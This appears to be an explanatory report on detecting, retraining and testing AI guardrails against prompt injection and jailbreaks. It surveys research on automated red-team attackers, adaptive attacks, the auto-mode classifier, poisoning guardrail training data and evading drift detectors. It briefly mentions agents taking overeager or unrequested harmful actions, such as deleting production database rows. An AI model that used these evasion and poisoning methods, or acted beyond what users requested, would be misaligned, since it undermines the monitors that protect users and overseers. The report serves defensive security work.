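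Staff write a description of the confirmed failure, including what separates harmful from harmless content, and attach at least 30 examples. Several language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless.

For a new technique, a model infers the rewriting rules and applies them to plain requests that Sangfor has already labelled. It rewrites both harmful and harmless requests in classical Chinese, so the guardrail can't do well by simply blocking classical Chinese. For a new harm, the harmless examples cover the same subject as the harmful ones. One pair contrasts harmful advice to turn on an extractor fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas, with harmless advice to open the windows and leave. The email company could pair an email containing a hidden instruction with a security newsletter that quotes one.

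After automated checks for wrong labels and gaps in coverage, the current guardrail judges each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail ever gets it wrong or averages 80% confidence or less. Sangfor keeps all the hard examples. For whichever class (harmful or harmless) the guardrail handles better, it adds half as many easy examples as hard ones, and for the other class it adds a quarter as many.

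With gambling advice, the old guardrail mostly erred by letting harmful requests through. The reported totals imply 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. Sangfor added 380 and 280 easy examples respectively, for a total of 2,740. Ming and colleagues compared this mix with three others:

| Training examples for gambling advice | Number | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
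|---|---|---|---|
| None (old guardrail) | – | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| All examples | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Easy examples weighted the opposite way | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% |
| Sangfor's mix | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |

Training only on hard examples was clearly worse, probably because the guardrail was no longer trained on what it already did well. Sangfor's mix was only slightly better than training on all the examples. The test had 399 harmless requests, so the difference between 2.0% and 1.5% is two requests. The mix's main benefit is a smaller training set, which matters because Sangfor retrains from the original base model each time, using the examples it kept for every earlier threat.

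The release rule uses the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision and is 100 for a perfect detector. If the new guardrail scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data. It releases the guardrail if the score is at least 95 and no earlier threat's score has fallen by more than 5 points. Any other result leads to a corrective round of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. Staff take over after two failed attempts.

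### What Sangfor's results show

The F1 score for gambling advice rose from 52.4 to 98.6. The real improvement is probably smaller, because Sangfor drew its test cases largely from requests the deployed guardrail had misjudged, which makes the old version look worse than it was on ordinary traffic. The score also depends on the mix of cases, almost half of which were harmful. At the email company, blocking 1.5% of harmless actions would produce about 15,000 false alarms a month. Sangfor's harmless cases were unusually difficult, so the rate on ordinary email should be lower, but the company would need to measure it.

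An update takes about 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the evidence, five to generate examples, three to check them and six to train. Two of the six updates described in detail also needed the corrective round, which adds eight hours. Sangfor's staff used to take 40 to 90 hours per threat, so the new process is between 1.7 and 5.6 times as fast. These figures exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat, which may well be longer than the update.

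Over two months, the system closed 14 of 15 threats, or about seven a month, compared with three or four when staff did the work by hand. A threat counted as closed when the guardrail passed Sangfor's release rule, which doesn't show that attackers stopped succeeding. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training. The models that write the guardrail's training examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were weak too. A company could easily overlook this problem if it tested only in its main language.

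The system also handles only a single request or a request with one reply, because most of Sangfor's traffic takes those forms. An attack that builds up over several messages, or an injection that takes effect three tool calls later, would need a different design.

Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, and they assessed their own company's product. They did test it on three published attack methods not used in training, and the final version scored between 92 and 97. Those tests contained no harmless requests, so they don't measure false alarms. Ming and colleagues have released their test sets, so outsiders can compare other guardrails on the same cases.

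### Why AdaptiveGuard missed ordinary-looking harm

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that triggers its own retraining. The guardrail measures how far each input lies from the average safe and average unsafe input in its training data, adjusting for how much each feature normally varies. If an input is further from both averages than almost all the training data, the guardrail treats it as new and updates itself. The update uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

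The researchers tested this on 1,050 prompts made with ten known jailbreak methods. The detector marked 95.5% of them as unusual, and 96.8% of all the inputs it marked were jailbreaks. The guardrail typically reached its best performance on a new jailbreak method after two updates, compared with four for Meta's LlamaGuard trained the same way. The guardrail's F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed around 85.

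These results come from favourable conditions. Every input used for an update really was a jailbreak, whereas at the email company harmless inputs, such as the first Portuguese emails, would also look unusual. The training prompts were all under 100 characters, so the detector may have been reacting partly to the jailbreaks' length. The guardrail was built on GPT-2, a very small, old model, and larger models may behave differently.

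In Sangfor's test, AdaptiveGuard did fairly well on new jailbreak techniques but never updated on two of the new harms: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, and dangerous safety advice. The advice about the extractor fan reads like any other household tip, with no strange characters, code or role-play, so the detector didn't flag it as unusual and the guardrail didn't update. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on the false territorial claims was 18.8, compared with 99.1 for Sangfor's final version.

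Sangfor's novelty score also measures distance, but from the ten closest conversations instead of an overall average, and it uses embeddings that capture a text's subject. This should make it better at noticing an unfamiliar subject in ordinary wording. However, Ming and colleagues don't say how many of the 15 threats the score found, and they acknowledge that most new harms came to light through customers, so the comparison supports listening to customers more than it supports either formula.

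### OpenAI's search for attacks on Atlas

OpenAI looks for attacks on Atlas, its browser agent, without waiting for customers to report them. Most of the attacks it trains Atlas against come from the automated attacker that produced the resignation letter. OpenAI trained this attacker, a language model, with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that worked. Before settling on an injection, the attacker can try it in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise it. Real attackers can't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage. Some of the resulting attacks unfold over dozens of steps and use strategies that hadn't appeared in human testing or outside reports.

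OpenAI focuses training on the attacks that still succeed against the agent. It also studies records of these attacks to improve its monitoring and the model's instructions, and it can have the attacker imitate techniques seen in real use.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger successor. GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it hadn't trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. An early version of GPT-Red discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

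### Internal search compared with live signals

An internal search can find a weakness before it harms anyone, and it can try thousands of variants of an attack that might appear only once in real traffic. But it covers only the situations its designers set up. For GPT-Red, each scenario specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as success. If nobody had thought of gambling advice as a harm, it would not have counted as a failure in any search, though the bank could recognise it immediately.

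Live signals are better at revealing new goals, unexpected uses of a product and the techniques that criminals prefer. But they arrive only after someone has been exposed, and they miss attacks that no detector or person notices. They are also scarce, so with 100 attacks a month, the email company may see a new technique once and never learn how it varies.

Published research and criminal forums fall between the two, since they can reveal a technique before it reaches a particular company. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and it also rewards researchers who report them.

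The two approaches work best together if live signals help decide where to search. The company learns from the payroll attack that someone wants its payroll file and knows that the assistant reads email. It can then search internally for other ways to reach the same file. The email company couldn't afford to train something like GPT-Red, but its developer might be able to, which is another reason to send the developer a reproduction of each confirmed attack.

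Even a large internal search doesn't replace live monitoring. OpenAI continues to use human testers and real-time monitoring alongside GPT-Red.

### Overfitting to the reported attack

A fix overfits when it works on the examples used to build it but not on other attacks. A rule that blocks the payroll email's exact wording is an obvious case. Retraining can overfit too if all the synthetic variants come from one model with a recognisable style.

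GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. If real attacks succeeded at the same rate, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding. In the outside benchmark that Schneier quoted, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 20.0% of the time. The two tests used different kinds of attack, so the gap doesn't measure overfitting, but it does show that a low failure rate against one attacker is a poor guide to the failure rate against others.

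The remedy is to generate varied examples and then test the fix on attacks that its builders haven't seen. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, producing more variants of each attack helped much more than using a more capable model to write them. Pal and colleagues keep near-duplicates and attacks from the same campaign together, so that they aren't split between the training and test data. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests leads to overfitting, and recommend regular attacks by human testers as well.

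### Forgetting earlier threats

Training a guardrail on a new threat can make it worse at detecting old ones, because the training changes parameters it uses to detect them. When Yang and colleagues retrained all of AdaptiveGuard's parameters instead of using LoRA, its F1 score on ordinary prompts fell from 85 to 80. They also updated one guardrail on ten jailbreak methods in turn and reported that it blocked all of them. However, they appear to have tested each method just after training on it, which wouldn't show whether the guardrail still blocked the first method after training on the tenth.

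Sangfor avoids most forgetting by training on the examples it kept for every earlier threat. The score for classical Chinese fell from 96.7 after the first update to 96.2 after the sixth.

The release rule would still allow a slow decline because it compares each guardrail only with the version just before it. A score could fall by 5 points in each of five updates, from 96.7 to 71.7, without breaking the rule. *HarnessX* (2026) describes this kind of failure in a system that automatically edits an agent's prompts, tools and settings. Each edit passed its own check, but small conflicts between reminders in the prompt built up until the agent began to fail at customer-service tasks. Prompt changes can therefore cause forgetting even without retraining.

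The email company should keep at least one test for every attack it has fixed and set a minimum score for every release. It should also compare each version with both the most recent earlier version and the best one.

### Overblocking harmless work

Most fixes make the system stricter, and it is easy to underestimate how many more harmless requests they will block when tests contain as many attacks as harmless requests. Pal and colleagues tried adding a list of forbidden requests to Uber's list of permitted ones. Missed cases fell from 47 to 20 out of 996, but wrongly blocked requests rose from 36 to 82 out of 1,004. If the same rates applied at the email company, the extra list would stop about three more attacks a month and block about 46,000 more harmless actions.

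Overblocking often happens because a guardrail has learned to recognise the form of an attack instead of its intent. Sangfor's original guardrail blocked 66.9% of the harmless role-play requests in its test set. After an update with paired examples, it blocked 1.7% and still caught about 98% of the harmful ones. Paired examples are therefore the best remedy when retraining. A better design can also help: Anthropic's newer guardrail, which checks exchanges in two stages as auto mode does, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while an earlier system had a refusal rate of 0.38%.

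Sometimes a company accepts more overblocking on purpose. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5's classifiers a larger safety margin than those of its other models, and says it may adjust them in response to feedback. It also gives some vetted users access to models without certain classifiers. Such exemptions make sense for jailbreak guardrails, which restrict the user, but they would be dangerous for injection guardrails because they would leave the exempt user unprotected.

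The email company can limit overblocking by giving every emergency rule an owner and an expiry date. Suppose a rule blocks all emails that contain a phrase from the payroll attack, including 40 harmless supplier emails a week. That may be acceptable for a few days. Once a retrained guardrail catches the attack and its variants, the company can remove the rule and save the supplier emails as harmless examples for the next update.

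## Testing whether a fix improved security

Suppose the email company releases a retrained guardrail in April. Analysts confirmed 90 attacks among the old guardrail's flags in March, but only 45 among the new one's in May. This drop alone doesn't show that the fix worked, because a better guardrail should find more attacks in the same traffic.

### Why a fall in flags is ambiguous

If analysts recognise every attack among the flags, the expected number of confirmed attacks is

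actions × prevalence × sensitivity.

In March, that was 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 90. Halving any of the three factors gives 45. The company counts its actions, so it can quickly rule out a drop in use. Chance is harder to rule out. If attacks arrived independently, the difference between the two months would have a standard deviation of about √(90 + 45) ≈ 12, and a fall of 45 would be far too large to be explained by chance. But attacks arrive in campaigns, and the end of one campaign of 45 emails would produce the same fall.

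Three further measurements help to separate the remaining explanations. The company can plant 200 known attacks in emails, replay March's 90 confirmed attacks through the current guardrail, and count the attacks found by its separate rules for outgoing actions, which found 50 in March. These are the results to expect:

| Explanation | Planted attacks flagged | March attacks flagged on replay | Attacks found by the outgoing rules |
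|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many attacks | 180 | 90 | 25 |
| A faulty update halved the guardrail's sensitivity | 90 | 45 | 50 |
| Attackers adopted wording that the guardrail misses | 180 | 90 | 50 |
| Attackers moved from emails to shared documents, which the guardrail doesn't screen | 180 | 90 | 50, half of them from documents |

Planted and replayed attacks reveal a broken guardrail, but they can't show whether a month with few alerts had few attacks or had attacks that evaded the guardrail. Only a detector that doesn't depend on the guardrail can show that, and it may also miss some attacks.

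If attackers turned to other companies, the results would match those in the top row. The email company would then face fewer attacks, but it might be no harder to attack than before. Its developer might notice where the attackers went.

Counts from live traffic can't show whether a fix worked, because they depend on what attackers choose to do. To test the fix, the company has to run the same attacks against the old and new versions of the system.

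### Tests on stored cases

The quickest test is to replay the original attack against the system as it was before the fix and as it is after. The attack should still work against the old version about as often as it used to. If it doesn't, the replay is probably missing something, and the attack's failure against the new version isn't evidence that the fix worked. If the attack used to work one time in ten, it has to fail 29 times in a row against the new version before the chance of seeing that result with an ineffective fix drops below 5%.

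The next step is to test the fix against new variants of the attack, written by someone who didn't build the fix and preferably with a different language model. The tests with and without the fix should otherwise be the same. Gavish explains that Google uses a standardised set of test material when it compares a Workspace product with and without a new defence, so that a difference in results comes from the defence.

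Suppose the held-out set contains 200 attacks, of which the old guardrail catches 180 and the new one 189. This can be good evidence of an improvement even though the confidence intervals for 90% and 94.5% overlap, because both versions faced the same attacks and the company can look at the ones on which they disagree. Suppose the new version caught 12 that the old one missed and missed 3 that the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that caught any of those 15 attacks, and the chance of the new version catching 12 or more of them would be 1.8%. This is McNemar's test. With a split of 8 to 3, the chance would be 11%, and the company would need more cases.

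Builders who adjust the fix after seeing its score have learned something about the held-out set, even if they never see the attacks. The company should replace the held-out set after a few rounds.

A new version must also pass the tests saved from earlier threats, and it must not disrupt ordinary work. Tests of attacks and tests of harmless actions need different data. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes tests of a reviewing agent that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may act outside a restricted area of the computer. On real internal traffic, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests. That traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test safety, so OpenAI used synthetic cases, where the reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions.

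That test counted requests as "harmless" if users had approved them. Given the results of Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, we can't assume that approved actions are safe, so some of the 0.9% of denials may have been correct. For the same reason, analysts should check a sample of the cases the email company labeled harmless.

### Silent running

In silent running, the new guardrail scores live traffic while only the old one can block anything. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect" setting for this, in which the guardrail reports what it finds but takes no action. Analysts only need to read the actions on which the two versions disagree. If those include 300 harmless emails that only the new version would have blocked, the company finds out before the new version can block any employee's email.

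The comparison between an old system and its replacement has to be fair. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) examines when to replace a network intrusion detector after a drift alert. The alert shows that the traffic has changed, not that a retrained detector would be better. In the original set-up, retraining did more harm than good on average. However, each new detector had only 512 training examples per class, compared with 2,000 for the old one, and had to use data scaling that suited the old one. When the new detectors had their own scaling and the same amount of training data as the old one, the average harm disappeared.

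They also replayed real traffic in its original order 13 times, and each time, always installing the new detector did at least as well overall as keeping the original. On average, testing replacements first helped only when the new detector was at a disadvantage. For the email company, testing is therefore most valuable after a hurried retraining on a few examples.

A change to the main model is harder to test silently. The company can let a second copy of the assistant propose actions without carrying them out, but once the two copies choose different actions, they are working on different tasks. The company also can't learn from a silent test how employees will react to the new version.

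### Staged release and the way back

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes what can happen when a security update isn't released in stages. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, releases software to its own employees first and then to growing shares of customers, and automatically returns to the old version if something goes wrong. It didn't do this for configuration changes. On 18 November 2025, an automatic update to its bot-detection classifier reached data centres in hundreds of cities at once, and the network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes.

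A second outage, on 5 December, began with a security fix that engineers were releasing gradually. According to Cloudflare (2025), an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so the engineers switched the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered an old bug that affected customers with about 28% of the company's web traffic for about 25 minutes. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for disabling a rule, but nobody had used it on that type of rule before. Companies should therefore rehearse their procedures for disabling or reversing changes before they need them. Cloudflare has since completed the changes that it says would have avoided both outages.

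The email company could first release the new guardrail to a random 5% of staff, who generate about 1,700 actions a day. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, they would see about eight false flags a day. If the actual rate were 2%, they would see about 33, and the company could reverse the release the same day. But this group would face only about five attacks a month, so a staged release would let the company detect overblocking and crashes long before it could measure the guardrail's sensitivity.

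### A release rule

The thresholds below are examples. The right values depend on how much harm an attack can do and how much blocked work the company can tolerate.

| Test | Condition for release | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | No success in 30 replays, while the old version still fails as often as before | Security lead |
| New variants | At least 90% of 200 stopped | Security lead |
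| Held-out set | More attacks gained than lost, with a McNemar result below 5% | Security lead, who also keeps the set |
| Earlier threats | Each above its minimum and within 3 points of the best earlier version | Security lead |
| Harmless traffic | No more than 0.6% flagged | Managers whose staff use the assistant |
| Silent running | One week, with no unexplained rise in flags for any department or language | Security lead and those managers |
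| Staged release | 5% of staff for two days, 25% for a week, then everyone; automatic return if the block rate doubles | Operations team |

A combined score, such as the one in Sangfor's release rule, can hide a loss in one area behind a gain in another. Separate thresholds for each area prevent this. The people who built the fix can suggest thresholds but shouldn't set them, and everyone should agree on them before seeing results.

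Fernández-Barrios and colleagues let a team install the new version, reject it, or defer the decision until there is more evidence. Deferring suits a result like the 8-to-3 split. They also point out that the cost of building the new version is already spent and shouldn't affect the decision. This applies even when a team has worked on a fix for a month.

If an attack is succeeding, the company can't wait two weeks. It could release a temporary rule after testing it on a replay of the attack and on last month's harmless emails, and running it for an hour on the security team's own accounts.

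### Apollo Research's retest of auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode provides a rare public example of a held-out retest. *Red-teaming auto mode* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to try to get dangerous actions past auto mode's classifier. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks along with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

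Apollo then tested the new version on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Suppose the held-out set had contained 1,000 attacks and the classifier had originally missed 120. If the fix caught half of those but missed 2% of the other 880, the classifier would catch 60 more attacks and miss about 18 that it used to catch. The miss rate would fall from 12% to 7.8%. The 18 new misses would still be worth examining, because an attacker may find them too.

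The held-out result is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the attacks Apollo had shared. The fall from 12% to 7% is weaker evidence because those figures include the shared attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks there were, so nobody else can calculate a confidence interval. It also doesn't report whether the stronger classifier blocks more harmless actions.

Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, and the average miss rate depends on the mix of attacks. If the classifier missed 2% of simple attacks and 22% of subtle ones, a test with three simple attacks for every subtle one would give 7%. The rate on real traffic would be 3% if 5% of attacks were subtle, and 14% if 60% were.

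The score also depends on timing. Apollo Research asks whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. A test that scores only the earlier moment would count a later block as a miss, even if the block prevented all the harm. Apollo plans to repeat such campaigns when developers release new versions of their monitors, which makes sense because each result applies to one version.

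### Why fixed tests overstate security

Even a held-out attack stays the same during the test, whereas a real attacker can keep revising an attack until it works. A fixed test measures the average result over attacks chosen in advance, but an attacker needs only the best one. For example, if a guardrail stops 99 of 100 techniques every time but never stops the last, it fails 1% of a fixed test, yet an attacker who finds that last technique succeeds every time.

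Recent experiments show how much more often attacks can succeed when they are adapted to a defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection. One classifier blocked every fixed attack, but 28% of attacks succeeded when adapted to it. Some defences held up, especially those that limit what the agent may do. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on fixed tests. That gap is partly due to the choice of test cases, because the fixed test used 420 cases and the adaptive test used 40 from a vulnerable subset. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, human testers succeeded in every scenario of a set where fixed attacks had all failed.

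Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Because attempts at the same scenario have a lot in common, the upper limit on the true success rate for a new scenario is closer to 4%, based on 72 scenarios, than to the 0.4% or so that 720 independent attempts would give. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model, not the versions tested. Later the same month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, usually worked. Both results can be correct, because the commissioned test used a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger made his specifically for auto mode.

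An adaptive test that finds nothing also needs careful interpretation. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to train an automated attacker against several defended models. Against most of them, the attacker never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of security.

A success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If attempts were independent, that would be about 7% per attempt. The email company could hire two testers for a week, let them see whether each attack worked, and record how long the testers took to succeed. If they had no success in 80 hours, that would support only a modest claim about security, but it would be more useful than a perfect score on last year's attacks.

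### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Tests with artificial attacks don't show whether a fix reduces harm to people in real use. Anthropic tried to measure this for auto mode using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 representing damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

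These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. The invented numbers below show why those rates matter.

| Mode | All sessions | Flagged | Flagged sessions with serious harm | Share of flagged | Per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% | 63 |
| Auto mode, equally likely to be flagged | 100,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% | 24 |
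| Auto mode, four times as likely to be flagged | 100,000 | 4,000 | 96 | 2.4% | 96 |

In the last row, auto mode has the lower percentage but causes more harm. All three rows omit harm in sessions that the pipeline didn't flag.

Users also chose their own mode. People who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand will have more manual sessions in which serious damage is possible, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more time to do damage and could make auto mode look worse. The data cover only accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and these owners may work differently from other customers.

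The grading could favour auto mode. Anthropic had already found that the classifier tends to infer consent that the user never gave. If the grading model does the same, it will label some unrequested actions as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. People could check this by grading a sample of sessions without knowing the mode or the grading model's scores.

Anthropic could have dealt with the problem of users choosing their own setting by picking at random which accounts switched to auto mode first. It could then have compared harm across all sessions in the two groups, flagged or not. It would have to count each account in its original group even if the user changed the setting, or users' choices would again affect the comparison. If the true rates of harm were 63 and 24 per 100,000 sessions, about 45,000 independent sessions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the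 difference. That is feasible for a large developer but not for the email company. Until someone runs such a comparison, the flagged sessions offer some support for auto mode, but the experiment with hired testers is stronger evidence because it compared people and the classifier on the same commands.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law applies to most of the numbers on a security dashboard. If managers reward analysts for closing flags, analysts can close them without reading them. A target for time to fix encourages engineers to block one phrase and declare the attack fixed, or to delay confirming the attack so that the measured time is shorter. "Attacks blocked" may be the worst of the three, because a team can raise it by lowering the guardrail's threshold and counting every flag as an attack. Counting flags this way at the email company would have given 5,090 "attacks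 blocked" in a month with 100 real attacks.

The company can still use some of these numbers if it pairs each one with another that gets worse when people cheat on the first. For example, analysts who close flags without reading them will miss planted attacks, and a fix that blocks one phrase will fail against new variants a month later. It also helps not to base bonuses on the figures and to have someone outside the team check a random sample of closed cases.

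A related problem is the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where looking is easiest. Security teams have thousands of test cases for instructions hidden in English text, so they measure how well a system handles those. They have far fewer for instructions hidden in Portuguese emails or images, or for attacks that develop over several weeks. Public incident collections are similarly biased towards what journalists report.

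The choice of categories can also change a headline figure. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewing agent denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues report in a footnote that the figure was 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. They explain that most of the additional misses were actions that weren't serious enough to deny. That may be right, but the result then depends on what the testers consider serious. The email company should include with its results a list of the kinds of attack it hasn't tested, or readers will assume the score covers them.

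### Six measures with their uncertainty

In workshops that Rao and colleagues ran, one participant said that practitioners ignore uncertainty in monitoring, although recording it is extremely important. The email company's monthly report could consist of six measures, shown here with invented results.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks known to have caused harm | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 expected a month |
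| Planted attacks flagged, also listed by technique | 180 of 200 (90%) | 85% to 93% |
| Missed attacks among higher-risk actions | 8, estimated from 1 found in 2,500 | 1 to about 40 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 50 of 10,000 checked (0.50%) | 0.38% to 0.66% |
| Earlier attacks that still fail when testers rewrite them | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70% to 97% |
| Time until hired testers succeed | 14 and 31 hours | Too few trials |

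The intervals account only for sampling error, not for the possibility that planted attacks are easier to catch than real ones or that analysts read an attack without recognizing it. Attacks known to have caused harm matter most to the company, but a change in their number takes the longest to detect, because a fall from two to none could easily be chance.

If next month's guardrail flags 174 of 200 newly planted attacks, the detection rate will have dropped from 90% to 87%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The company should check whether the six extra misses share a technique before it changes anything. If all six hid their instructions in calendar invitations, that technique is worth investigating regardless of the overall rate.

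## Protecting the feedback process from manipulation

A stranger's email to the company can affect later versions of the guardrail as well as the assistant's next reply. If the guardrail flags the email, an analyst labels it, and engineers may later use it for retraining. The company needs such examples, but an attacker can write emails to manipulate what the guardrail learns. Security researchers call this poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting the data a system learns from.

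Spam filters had this problem long before language models did. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless, or stop a victim from receiving particular legitimate emails. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam".

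### Four aims

An attacker may want the guardrail to treat an attack as harmless. If the attacker succeeds, sensitivity falls only for that technique, so overall sensitivity barely changes. Warning signs include a burst of "harmless" labels for one kind of email, especially from accounts that seldom gave feedback before, and attacks that the guardrail no longer flags but the rules for outgoing actions still detect.

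Other attackers want the guardrail to block harmless users, such as everyone who mentions a certain supplier. False alarms then cluster around one name, subject or file format. The company may respond by raising the guardrail's threshold. This lets more real attacks through, which may have been the attackers' goal. Bursztein also warns against assuming that whoever seems to benefit from abuse is responsible for it, because attackers sometimes try to get innocent users punished. A hidden instruction in a supplier's email is therefore a reason to investigate before blocking the supplier permanently.

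If a drift detector compares each week only with the one before, an attacker can gradually shift the reference data until an attack looks normal. The company normally receives about 20 outside emails a day that score just below the guardrail's threshold. If an attacker sends two more a day in the first week, four in the second and so on, the count reaches 60 a day after 20 weeks. Two thirds of those emails are hostile, but no week differs much from the last. The warning sign is a growing distance from an old baseline while the weekly changes stay small. A detector that always compared with March and used an alert threshold of three standard deviations above normal (about 33 a day) would raise an alert by about the seventh week.

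The fourth aim is to overwhelm analysts with false alarms. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes attackers who send junk to trigger detections and waste analysts' time, or who flood the people approving an AI agent's actions with requests. If junk added 5,000 flags to the email company's usual 5,090, and analysts still read only 5,090, chosen at random, they would see about 45 of the 90 real attacks. Merging identical texts defeats a simple flood, but it doesn't help if every email differs. A sudden rise in low-severity flags from new senders with no apparent goal is a reason to look more closely at risky actions elsewhere.

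### Poisoning a guardrail with real jailbreaks

Peng and colleagues' method of retraining a guardrail on imitations of a caught jailbreak can also multiply a poisoned example. Huang, Chang and colleagues tested this on Meta's LlamaGuard 4 in *Rapid Poison* (2026). Their attacker could submit only working jailbreaks and couldn't change any labels or harmless examples, but 18 of the roughly 900 jailbreaks also contained instructions aimed at the language model that writes the imitations. That model then wrote the text the attacker wanted, and the company's software labelled it unsafe. The poisoned examples made up at most 1% of the training data.

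With that 1%, the researchers could make the guardrail flag 98% of harmless questions about professional law, compared with almost none after clean training. The guardrail flagged 78% of harmless questions on average across five targeted subjects, but only 4.7% of those on other subjects. A second version of the attack made the guardrail treat a chosen topic as a sign of safety, so it missed up to 96% of harmful requests that mentioned the topic.

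Huang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first, a language model that screened submissions, missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. The second, writing the imitations with a model trained to resist prompt injection, worked better and cut false alarms on the law questions from 98% to zero. But the attacks used fixed wording, and an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better. The researchers didn't attack a live system, so the results don't show how easily someone could get 18 poisoned jailbreaks into a real company's training data.

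### Attacks on drift detectors for malware

An attack that fools a classifier may still look unusual enough for a drift detector to catch. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, August 2026) tested whether an attacker could get past both the classifier and the detector, using two detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE measures how far a file lies from the average harmless file and the average malicious one, in a compressed representation learned by a neural network. Transcendent checks whether a file fits its predicted class as well as earlier files did, and fits the other class poorly. In most of the tests, an analyst examined the 500 files that the detector ranked as most unusual. The attacker succeeded only if the classifier labeled a malicious file harmless and the file stayed out of those 500.

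The attacker knew 10% of the defender's original training files but had no access to the defender's models, so it built imitations of those models. The attacker could add features to a file but not remove any, because removing features might break the file. To poison the defender's models, the attacker could also publish harmless files that the defender would collect, label correctly and use for retraining.

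This table gives the share of modified malware that the classifier missed, before counting any that the drift detector would have caught.

| Malware and size of the change | Missed without poisoning | Missed after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, small | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, medium | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 200 features | 98.3% | 99.9% |

Modifying the malware alone evaded the classifier most of the time, and poisoning raised the evasion rate by 2 to 16 percentage points. The poisoning involved adding 1,000 files to the Windows training data and 4,000 to the Android data.

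Evading the drift detector as well was harder. Against CADE, a very large change could make a file look unlike anything in the training data, which brought it to the analyst's attention. Adding more poisoned files could also reduce the attacker's success, because CADE's network had to tell them all apart and pushed them away from the average harmless file. Transcendent was much easier to evade when it used an ordinary classifier's representation instead of one like CADE's.

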